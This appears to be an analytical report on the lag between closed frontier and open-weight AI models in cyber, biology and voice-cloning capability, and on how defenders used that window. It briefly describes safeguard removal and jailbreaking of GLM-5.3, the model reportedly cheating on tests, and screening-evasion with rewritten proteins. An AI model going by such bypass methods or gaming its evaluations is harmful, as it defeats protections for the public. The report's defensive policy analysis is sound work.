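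The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer, multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The scenarios weren't identical, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

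Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on open-source code with deliberately added flaws. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training had helped it. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so tests on familiar code can overstate how well any model would search a company's private software.

### Why the dates disagree

In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag than CAISI had. Barry and his colleague Jaeho Lee found that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's cyber index was level with the best closed models' scores from six to seven months earlier.

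| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, single tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI and Epoch AI used different sets of tests, and because closed models improve unevenly, a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in the estimated lag. After the models of February 2026, the next big jump in cyber ability came with Mythos Preview on 7 April. An open-weight model that equals Mythos Preview in mid-August is four months behind. If it scores slightly lower, its nearest match is a February model, and it is six months behind. The CAISI and Epoch AI estimates differ by roughly this much, though neither organisation has confirmed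 this explanation.

The starting date also matters. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement is January or February, but six to seven months before 16 October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, is when Mythos Preview appeared. A defender who counts from the wrong date could misplace the end of the window by two months.

For writing browser exploits, the window closed around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, if Z.ai's two weeks ran from its own announcement. It may have stayed open longer for attacks that require moving through a whole network. Andrew Strait's June estimate implied early September at the soonest, so it was only days off. Anthropic forecast that month that many other developers would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. But one developer publishing its weights was enough to end the exclusivity, and a bank that had planned for December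 would have been more than three months late.

### How Z.ai released the model

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, whereas Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview to do so. Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. It said it would widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", which Baptista and Chen of Reuters compare to Anthropic's language about Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing open weights.

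Two weeks is also the longest embargo that the Linux distributors' list allows, and it is meant for finishing a fix to one known flaw. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or higher severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Z.ai's partners could test the model in two weeks, but maintainers could hardly have repaired that many flaws in that time.

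Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It then published the weights under a licence with very few conditions, and only the refusal training remained in them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of writing exploits.

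GLM-5.3's refusal training was also easy to bypass or remove. The model refused an openly malicious request in Anthropic's tests, but simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. Several developers published modified versions within days of the launch. When Anthropic made its own modified version, the refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to 2 or 3%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Anthropic says the same techniques failed against its safeguarded Claude models, which is partly because outsiders don't have access to the weights. Irregular encountered no refusals when it tested the official version of GLM-5.3.

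Fasano and colleagues accept that an open release also helps defenders. A small security firm that Anthropic would never have invited can now search its own code with GLM-5.3, without the risk that a provider refuses its requests, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

### Was there anything left to withhold?

Uren had called the debate over Mythos moot in June, two months before GLM-5.3, and he had some evidence. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test in which models had to rediscover and exploit flaws the testers had already found in real systems, including a way to take over accounts at a major American bank. The open-weight GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6. In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates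 AI hacking threat* (2026).

These results mostly concern skills that Mythos Preview shared with many other models. Its clearest lead was in building complete exploits for difficult targets, where GPT-5.5 was well behind on ExploitBench. Some of that lead may have come from higher spending, since the Mythos Preview runs cost about $36,000 and a similar number of GPT-5.5 runs cost about $3,000. But GLM-5.2, released in June, still couldn't do any of the 100 tasks on which GLM-5.3 later had some success.

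Chrome is an unusually hard target because experts have audited it for years. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, which helped create ExploitBench, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* that the results might not carry over to a web application. Uren was probably right about poorly maintained company websites, which attackers could already break into with open-weight models. But Anthropic's decision kept a useful ability to attack browsers and operating systems from most attackers for four to five months.

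### What the head start left behind

The patches that users installed remained effective, but some flaws were still undiscovered after months of searching. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find new ones in a browser, even though Glasswing partners had been searching such software since spring. The browser may have been a minor one, but Z.ai also found flaws in operating systems and browser engines.

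The other benefit of early access, having a better model than the attackers, lasted only for defenders who kept moving to newer models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI describes it as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. By September, a hospital that had relied on Mythos Preview's findings and done nothing more faced attackers with an equivalent tool.

### Attacks since August

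Investigators have documented AI-assisted attacks since the weights came out, but none of the best-documented cases is known to have involved GLM-5.3. Some of the models on the server that Google described in November were almost certainly open-weight, which confirms that criminals use such models but not that they needed one as strong as GLM-5.3. Researchers think language models also helped attackers prepare the PaperCut campaign in August, but nobody has publicly established which ones.

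A lack of evidence of misuse means less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no provider has records of how people use a downloaded model. Even the case of the hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies came to light through his carelessness. Uren explains that researchers obtained a copy of his working files from a server he had compromised, where he had also been editing his CV. A more careful criminal using an open-weight model might never appear in such a study.

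In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products, but they cover only about two months after GLM-5.3's release. They also might not capture an increase in attacks on small firms with few published flaws. Claims that GLM-5.3 has already caused a wave of attacks, or that it has proved harmless, are guesses for now.

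### Zero Energy and the next window

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, within days of GLM-5.3's weights becoming available, so a new window opened almost as soon as the previous one closed. In December AISI showed how much had changed, using a series of harder simulated networks it had built with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the network AISI used in April and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

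AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to get the same results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

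If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind frontier models, one could match GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability between early January and early April 2027. Defenders who first paid attention in December would have between a few weeks and four months to prepare. A nine-month lag, which Tom's Hardware reported as possible for Chinese models, would give them until June.

Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, but they typically take three months. He also advises them to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, while American federal agencies have 12 to 18 months just to remove unsupported routers and firewalls. Few organisations will make either change in a few weeks.

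Other items on his list are quicker. Without waiting for a software maker, an organisation can disconnect services that don't need to be on the internet, protect its administrators' accounts and check that its backups work. He admits that none of these measures is new, but they suit the threat in Zero Energy, because the models there found routes that the network's designers hadn't known about and so couldn't have patched.

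## DNA synthesis screening and preparation against biological misuse

Screening DNA orders can deny an attacker something they need, as disconnecting a service from the internet does. Anyone who wants to turn a dangerous design on a computer into a real virus or toxin usually has to buy DNA, and the supplier can refuse to sell it. Toner lists this screening first among her biosecurity measures.

### From a text file to a tube of DNA

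Biologists write a gene as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA. A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. This is called nucleic acid synthesis, because DNA and its relative RNA are nucleic acids. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research.

DNA suppliers that screen their orders check who is ordering, whether the institution exists and whether the work makes sense for it. Software also compares the sequence with lists of dangerous pathogen and toxin genes and flags anything too similar. An employee reviews the flagged orders, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to want part of a virus. The employee can ask for an explanation or refuse the sale.

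*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early report on the Microsoft project described below, calls synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical instructions. A model can propose a protein, but no cell will make it until somebody inserts the matching DNA. The supplier sees the same order whether the customer got the design from a textbook, a closed model or a downloaded model with its refusals removed.

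DNA synthesis screening has gaps. Many large suppliers belong to a consortium with a common standard, but membership is voluntary, and companies save money by skipping the checks. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. Screening software flags only sequences that resemble entries on its lists, a weakness that AI protein design made worse.

### Rewritten proteins

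A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Design software uses this to suggest new versions of a protein, which is very useful for developing medicines. A team led by Microsoft wanted to know whether the same software could rewrite a dangerous protein so that screening no longer recognised it.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of four commercial screening systems. The team used open-source software to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through the systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Microsoft's summary says that thousands went undetected. The team worked only on computers, and GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, notes that nobody knows how well the proteins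 would work in reality.

The researchers then helped the screening companies write patches, and three of the four systems were upgraded. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. That figure covers only the variants the team thought most likely to keep their harmful function, so it can't be compared directly with the thousands missed from the whole collection. If a supplier follows the standard, it will at least have checked the identity of any customer whose order the software misses.

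Publishing the variants would have given attackers a list of sequences to try. The team withheld the sensitive data and part of the method, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva that works on DNA screening. Researchers must apply for access, and the organisation checks who they are and what they plan to do with the material. The journal *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the study.

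One scientist who commented through Britain's Science Media Centre was glad that the team had recognised the problem early, but thought it would be much harder to predict dangerous proteins that don't yet exist. Screening software can learn to recognise a disguised version of a known toxin, but it has nothing to compare a protein with if no dangerous relative is on the list. IDT, a large DNA supplier, says the study recommends continually testing screening tools against new designs, so this defence needs upkeep.

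### Did the team use an open-weight lag?

Strictly speaking, exclusivity, the first of the five premises, didn't hold for the capability. The design software was already public, so attackers could have downloaded it before the team began.

The team kept its discovery of a gap in the screening tools private and published only after the upgrades, so the case is closer to Kaminsky's embargo on the DNS flaw than to Anthropic's early access programme. The upgrades also depended on someone deciding to look for a gap. If an attacker had looked first, suppliers would have had no warning.

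Even so, the study is useful evidence that a defence in biology can be feasible and fairly quick. The team needed only a few screening companies to cooperate, and the thousands of laboratories that order DNA had nothing to install. This avoided delays like a factory owner's wait for an annual shutdown, but better screening software doesn't help with suppliers that don't screen at all.

Defenders may have time to prepare for future biological design tools before open models match them. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, expects differences in data to widen the gap between open and proprietary biological models. It also reports that more companies are selling biological design through websites while keeping the weights and data private. If that continues, some design abilities could stay closed for longer than chatbots'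 abilities do. NTI adds that limited access may protect against some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do, which would give defenders less warning.

### When chatbots matched virologists

A different worry is that chatbots will help an inexperienced person carry out laboratory work that experts already know how to do. In this case closed models came first, so the argument for a defensive window does apply.

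Much of the evidence comes from tests of practical knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. Test takers must work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, often with a photograph. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the questions often rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up in the lab, and that the answers shouldn't be findable online. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with.

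The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the change a little earlier. Models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Late in 2024, they began to write experimental protocols that the institute's reviewers judged accurate. The report also found that models are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting, though this is the largest gap it found, not a typical one.

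Toner concluded in April 2025 that the world had already entered the adaptation buffer for models that can help novices create known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. A month later Anthropic added extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 at its release, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain and use biological weapons.

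In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities, described Anthropic's concern that Opus 4 could help people make biological weapons as a warning. DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it, and he expected a freely downloadable model with Opus 4's abilities to follow. He conceded that Anthropic might be mistaken about the danger, that few people want to use biological weapons, and that materials could be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, but he didn't think anyone should rely on any of this.

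"Can't rule out" is a much weaker statement than "found", and a health ministry could fairly have asked for more evidence before spending money. But by the end of May 2025, two leading developers had publicly warned of the risk and specified who might gain the ability.

### When open-weight models caught up

A four-month window after Opus 4 would have ended in late September 2025, but on one measure it closed sooner. On 5 August, OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b after testing how dangerous it could become if someone tampered with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already available to download, did about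 as well.

If the window opened with o3 in mid-April, it lasted less than four months. It may have lasted only six weeks, until the release of R1-0528 on 28 May. Both are shorter than the six to seven months that Barry estimated for cyber capability.

There are three reasons to treat these dates with caution. OpenAI was deciding whether to release its own model, and a finding that rivals had already published something similar made the release easier to justify. The best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may be too easy to show differences between them. A closed model could also be more useful in ways the test doesn't measure. Finally, the test compared open models with OpenAI's own closed model, not with Claude Opus 4, whose release had prompted Adler's warning.

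The frontier has moved since then, creating another period to prepare before open-weight models catch up. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Both versions beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. They also did well on longer autonomous tasks, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI found for cyber, they would match GPT-5.5 between late August and late November 2026, counting from its general release on 23 April.

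Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result reflects the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter on AI and biology, summarises two papers as showing that refusals in this field "tell you almost nothing". Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals, so defenders have more reason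 to focus on physical steps, such as ordering DNA.

### What governments did with the months

American rules on DNA screening were changing while the first window was open. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the White House science office had published a framework in April 2024 that told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. This pressured suppliers to screen, but it didn't bind buyers spending private money or suppliers with no federally funded customers.

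On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline fell on 3 August, two days before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and passed without a replacement. Many suppliers kept screening voluntarily, but a company deciding whether to pay for better software didn't know what the next rules would require.

In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would legally require DNA suppliers to screen orders. NTI called the bill the most significant policy development in its spring survey. Open-weight models had matched closed ones on OpenAI's test six months earlier. The bill cannot protect anyone until Congress passes it, officials write the detailed rules and companies comply.

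The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers of risky biological products as part of a planned Biotech Act. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which often takes more than a year.

Screening can only make an attack harder to carry out. Toner also wanted preparation for an outbreak that happens anyway, including universal flu vaccines, factories that can quickly scale up a new vaccine, and better disease monitoring. In May 2025 the American health department announced a programme worth about $500 million for vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. But on 5 August, the day gpt-oss-120b came out, it said it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost as much. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster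 than most other kinds, and a response to an unexpected pathogen needs that speed. The department attributed the decision to doubts about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness, not to AI.

Biology also has a small counterpart to Project Glasswing. *Five Things* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was giving GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to vetted biodefence partners. Early access may help a laboratory find a promising vaccine or treatment sooner. It won't shorten clinical trials or factory construction nearly as much, and either can take longer than the lag between frontier and open-weight models.

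Of these efforts, only the upgrade of the screening tools certainly reached working systems, and researchers and companies did it without being legally required to. The team was worried about design software rather than chatbots, so the upgrade would probably have gone ahead even if o3 and Claude Opus 4 had never existed.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

If chatbots helped novices a great deal in practice, failing to use the first window would have been a serious mistake. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers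 off.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus was a harmless kind used in gene therapy. Apart from safety training, nobody taught them laboratory skills. They were given only a goal for each task, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging success didn't know which group each participant was in.

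The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

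Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same factor applied to the whole sequence, about 9% of the novices would finish it instead of 7%. The AI group also got further even when it failed. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members who succeeded at growing cells tended to do so about six days sooner.

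A model that beats 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test gave beginners little measurable help with practical work. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but often gave wrong answers when the work required analysing sequences or choosing materials. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less than they expected, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

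NTI similarly describes the gap between what AI can compute and what it can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. If this is right, chatbots reached expert scores before they became very useful to novices, which gave defenders some time beyond the open-weight lag. It would also explain why no known AI-assisted outbreak followed the August 2025 releases, even if no one's preparations helped.

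The trial's results could overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to get an order past a DNA supplier or find equipment, and most real novices would do worse. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others or already have some training. Someone with a biology degree might know when a model's answer is wrong and ask again. Five people finished with only the internet, so novices had some chance of success before chatbots could help them, and screening is worthwhile even if AI adds little.

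The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and GPT-5.5 scored well above the human experts the following spring. Only another trial could show whether the newer models help novices more. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work on 22 August 2025, 17 days after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, and published their results six months later, on 18 February 2026. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so a government that waits for such a trial before acting is likely to get the results after an open-weight model has caught up with the models tested.

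## Voice cloning and voice authentication at banks

Banks can respond to voice cloning by asking customers for a different proof of identity, which is much simpler than what governments must do to prepare for an engineered virus. OpenAI recommended switching in March 2024, when it announced a voice-cloning model but kept it from general release. A year earlier, a journalist had used a free cloning tool to get into his own bank account. Some large banks were still using voice checks in late 2026.

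### How a voiceprint check works

To sign up for Lloyds Bank's voice check, a customer phones the bank, confirms their identity in the usual way and repeats a set phrase, "My voice is my password". Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* explains that the bank needs at least three strong recordings. Software measures more than 100 characteristics of the voice and stores them as a voiceprint. On later calls the customer repeats the phrase, and the software compares the new recording with the voiceprint. It has to tolerate some variation, since Lloyds says it recognises customers who have a cold. If the check fails, the bank falls back on security questions.

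Banks adopted voice checks because the answers to security questions leak. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, says in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that criminals already have most people's personal data. By its own figures, HSBC UK (2021) credited its voice check with stopping almost £249 million of telephone fraud in a year, or about £89 for each of the 2.8 million customers enrolled. These figures don't show how much fraud another kind of check would have stopped.

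A cloning model needs only a short recording of the target and the text it should speak. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, described a Microsoft system called VALL-E that needs three seconds of speech. It works in three steps:

1. An audio compression program turns the recording into numbers, 75 sets of eight for each second, so three seconds become 1,800 numbers. The first numbers in each set capture broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add detail.
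2. A language model, which works much like the one behind a chatbot, predicts the numbers that would follow if the same person read out the requested text.
3. The compression program turns the predicted numbers back into sound.

VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people, so it needs no further training to imitate a new voice.

The bank's software tests only whether a sound resembles the customer's voice, and a cloning model produces that resemblance. The fixed phrase makes the attack easier, because a thief with a cloning model can type the phrase and use any recording of the customer, rather than needing one of the customer saying those exact words. Afterwards the customer can't change their voice as they would a stolen password.

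### Lloyds, February 2023

Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, tested whether a clone of his voice could get him into his own Lloyds account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 485* dates the case to 22 February 2023. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice*, he describes uploading about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, which charged him nothing and didn't ask for identification. He phoned the bank, typed in his date of birth and played a phrase in the cloned voice. Lloyds' system rejected the clone several times, then accepted it after he made some adjustments. He could then see his balance and recent transactions.

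Lloyds replied that it knew about synthetic voices and was using countermeasures. It said it had not seen a case of anyone using a synthetic voice to defraud its customers, that the voice check had greatly reduced telephone fraud, and that criminals preferred other methods.

Cox tested one account with several minutes of clear audio, and most of the other cloning services he tried had trouble with his British accent. His test shows that a clone could get through, but not how often. Even an unreliable clone can be useful to a thief who can keep calling. If each attempt independently has a one in five chance of success, the chance of getting in within five calls is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A bank that keeps a voice check therefore needs to limit repeated attempts as well as improve the software.

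### What OpenAI withheld and what it advised

OpenAI built its own voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. It could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second recording. OpenAI announced the model on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, saying it would preview it but not release it widely for the time being. The company was worried about misuse, especially in an election year.

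A small group of partners had been testing the model since late 2023. One, a medical institute, used audio from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI watermarked the generated audio and monitored how partners used the model.

OpenAI's first recommendation, which banks could follow without access to Voice Engine, was to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. It also suggested public education, rules to protect people's voices, and better ways to trace where recordings came from.

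But OpenAI had had the model for more than a year by then. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), published that June, the company began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023 and using it in ChatGPT that September, though only with voices recorded by professional actors. The post repeated the advice to phase out voice authentication and said that Voice Engine still wasn't widely available.

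Some people in the industry rejected OpenAI's advice. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) called it misguided and compared it to retreating from a battlefield while the threat was growing. ValidSoft sells voice verification and would lose business if banks followed the advice, but there is a reasonable argument on its side. A bank that drops its voice check and goes back to asking for a date of birth may become easier to defraud.

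### Did Microsoft hold back VALL-E for the same reason?

Microsoft published the VALL-E paper in January 2023 but didn't release any code. AI Business' *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* suggests that Microsoft might have withheld it because of the danger of misuse, since the VALL-E paper mentions that people could use the system to fool voice identification.

In June 2024 the company described a successor, VALL-E 2. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed it was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than genuine recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. The claim covers only two standard collections of recordings, and the researchers didn't test the voices against a bank's software.

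Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls VALL-E 2 purely a research project, with no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. The same page lists fooling voice identification among the risks but doesn't give that as the reason for keeping the model private. Microsoft may have withheld it out of caution, or may not have wanted to turn a research system into a product. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft didn't advise banks to change anything.

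### Tools that anyone could already use

Withholding these models could have given banks time only if attackers had no good substitute, and by March 2024 they had several. Entrepreneur reported that ElevenLabs, valued at $1.1 billion in January 2024, had launched its test version about a year earlier. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* reports that the security company Recorded Future documented criminals selling voice cloning as a service as early as 2023.

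Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the voice security company Pindrop published research on attacks against call centres. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* reports that, according to Pindrop, scammers were already combining synthetic voices with automated calling to get past the checks in telephone menus. Some had used cloned voices to change customers' email and home addresses. Pindrop sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in publicising them.

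Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence zfalšuje hlas bankovního poradce k nerozeznání* describes an undergraduate thesis at Brno University of Technology, defended in June 2024, that used free, open-source tools to produce voice deepfakes in real time. The tools may be older than the thesis.

| Voice-cloning tool | Known to exist by | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Microsoft's researchers |
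| ElevenLabs | February 2023 | Anyone |
| Services sold by criminals | 2023 | Anyone willing to pay |
| Voice Engine's custom voices | March 2024 | A small group of partners |
| Open-source real-time tools | June 2024 | Anyone able to run them |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | Microsoft's researchers |

Cox's test took place less than two months after the VALL-E paper and 401 days before OpenAI told banks to phase out voice checks. Voice cloning was therefore no longer exclusive when the warning came. OpenAI's advice was still sound, but banks had no protected period to follow it.

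Withholding may have had a smaller benefit, because the withheld models needed less audio. Cox gave ElevenLabs five minutes of speech, while Voice Engine needed 15 seconds and VALL-E needed three. Few people have five minutes of clear speech online, but many have a short clip, so the withheld models would have put more people at risk. This difference probably didn't last, since ITPro cites research by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio gave an 85% voice match.

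### What banks did with the warning

Eight months after OpenAI's advice, two more British banks accepted a cloned voice. Devlin (2024) reported the test on 29 November in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*. Shari Vahl, a BBC reporter, had an expert clone her voice from a radio interview. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl recounts playing the cloned voice over the phone to Santander and Halifax, which both let her in. It worked with studio speakers and with an ordinary iPad.

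Vahl was calling from her registered phone number, so a thief would first have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. Santander checks both the phone number and the voice, according to Finextra's *Santander introduces voice and phone ID authentication for UK phone banking*. Once a clone can pass the voice check, most of the protection comes from the phone number. In Cox's call to Lloyds, the other check was his date of birth, which criminals can often find in leaked data.

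Neither reporter described moving any money, but access to an account can help a fraudster even without a transfer. Vahl had recently interviewed a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

Santander said it hadn't seen any fraud resulting from its voice check. Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, defended its check in nearly the same words Lloyds had used 21 months earlier. Santander and Halifax said voice checks were more secure than asking customers for information they know. They may be right, but OpenAI hadn't suggested going back to security questions. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, had told Vice that organisations should switch to multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof.

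Banks may also struggle to notice this kind of fraud. When a clone succeeds, the bank's records show that the customer passed the check. To detect the fraud, someone has to dispute the call, and an investigator then has to suspect that the recorded voice is fake. A bank that honestly reports no cases may therefore have missed some.

Halifax still offered voice recognition in November 2025, when a customer asked to set it up. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, reports in its decision *DRN 6253088* that Halifax found him ineligible and told him about other security measures. Lloyds was still offering Voice ID on 24 November 2026. It says on its website that "only you will be able to access your bank account information using your voice", although Cox had shown otherwise nearly four years earlier. On the same page, Lloyds advises people who speak through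 a synthesiser not to enrol, because some of these machines share a voice.

American banks disclosed less. Vice named TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo as having similar checks, and none of them answered its questions about AI voices. HSBC and the broker Schwab didn't answer similar questions in time for NewsNation's *Bank warns of voice-based AI scams*. Some banks may have withdrawn voiceprints without announcing it, since an announcement would draw attention to the weakness. No bank is widely known to have dropped voiceprints and given OpenAI's warning as its reason, and neither Santander nor Halifax mentioned the warning in the replies Vahl published.

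### Pressure from regulators and from OpenAI's chief executive

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau responded after Cox sent it a video of his test. It said companies were "on notice that they'll be held accountable for shoddy practices", whatever technology they used, but did not tell banks to stop using voiceprints. According to NewsNation, the Senate's banking committee also cited his article, among several others. Lawyers had already sued a group of financial institutions over voiceprints in September 2022, but that case concerned customers' privacy under Californian law, and a bank could address that complaint by asking for consent.

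Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the warning to the financial industry at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) quotes him as terrified that some institutions still accepted voiceprints. "AI has fully defeated that," he said. He also predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

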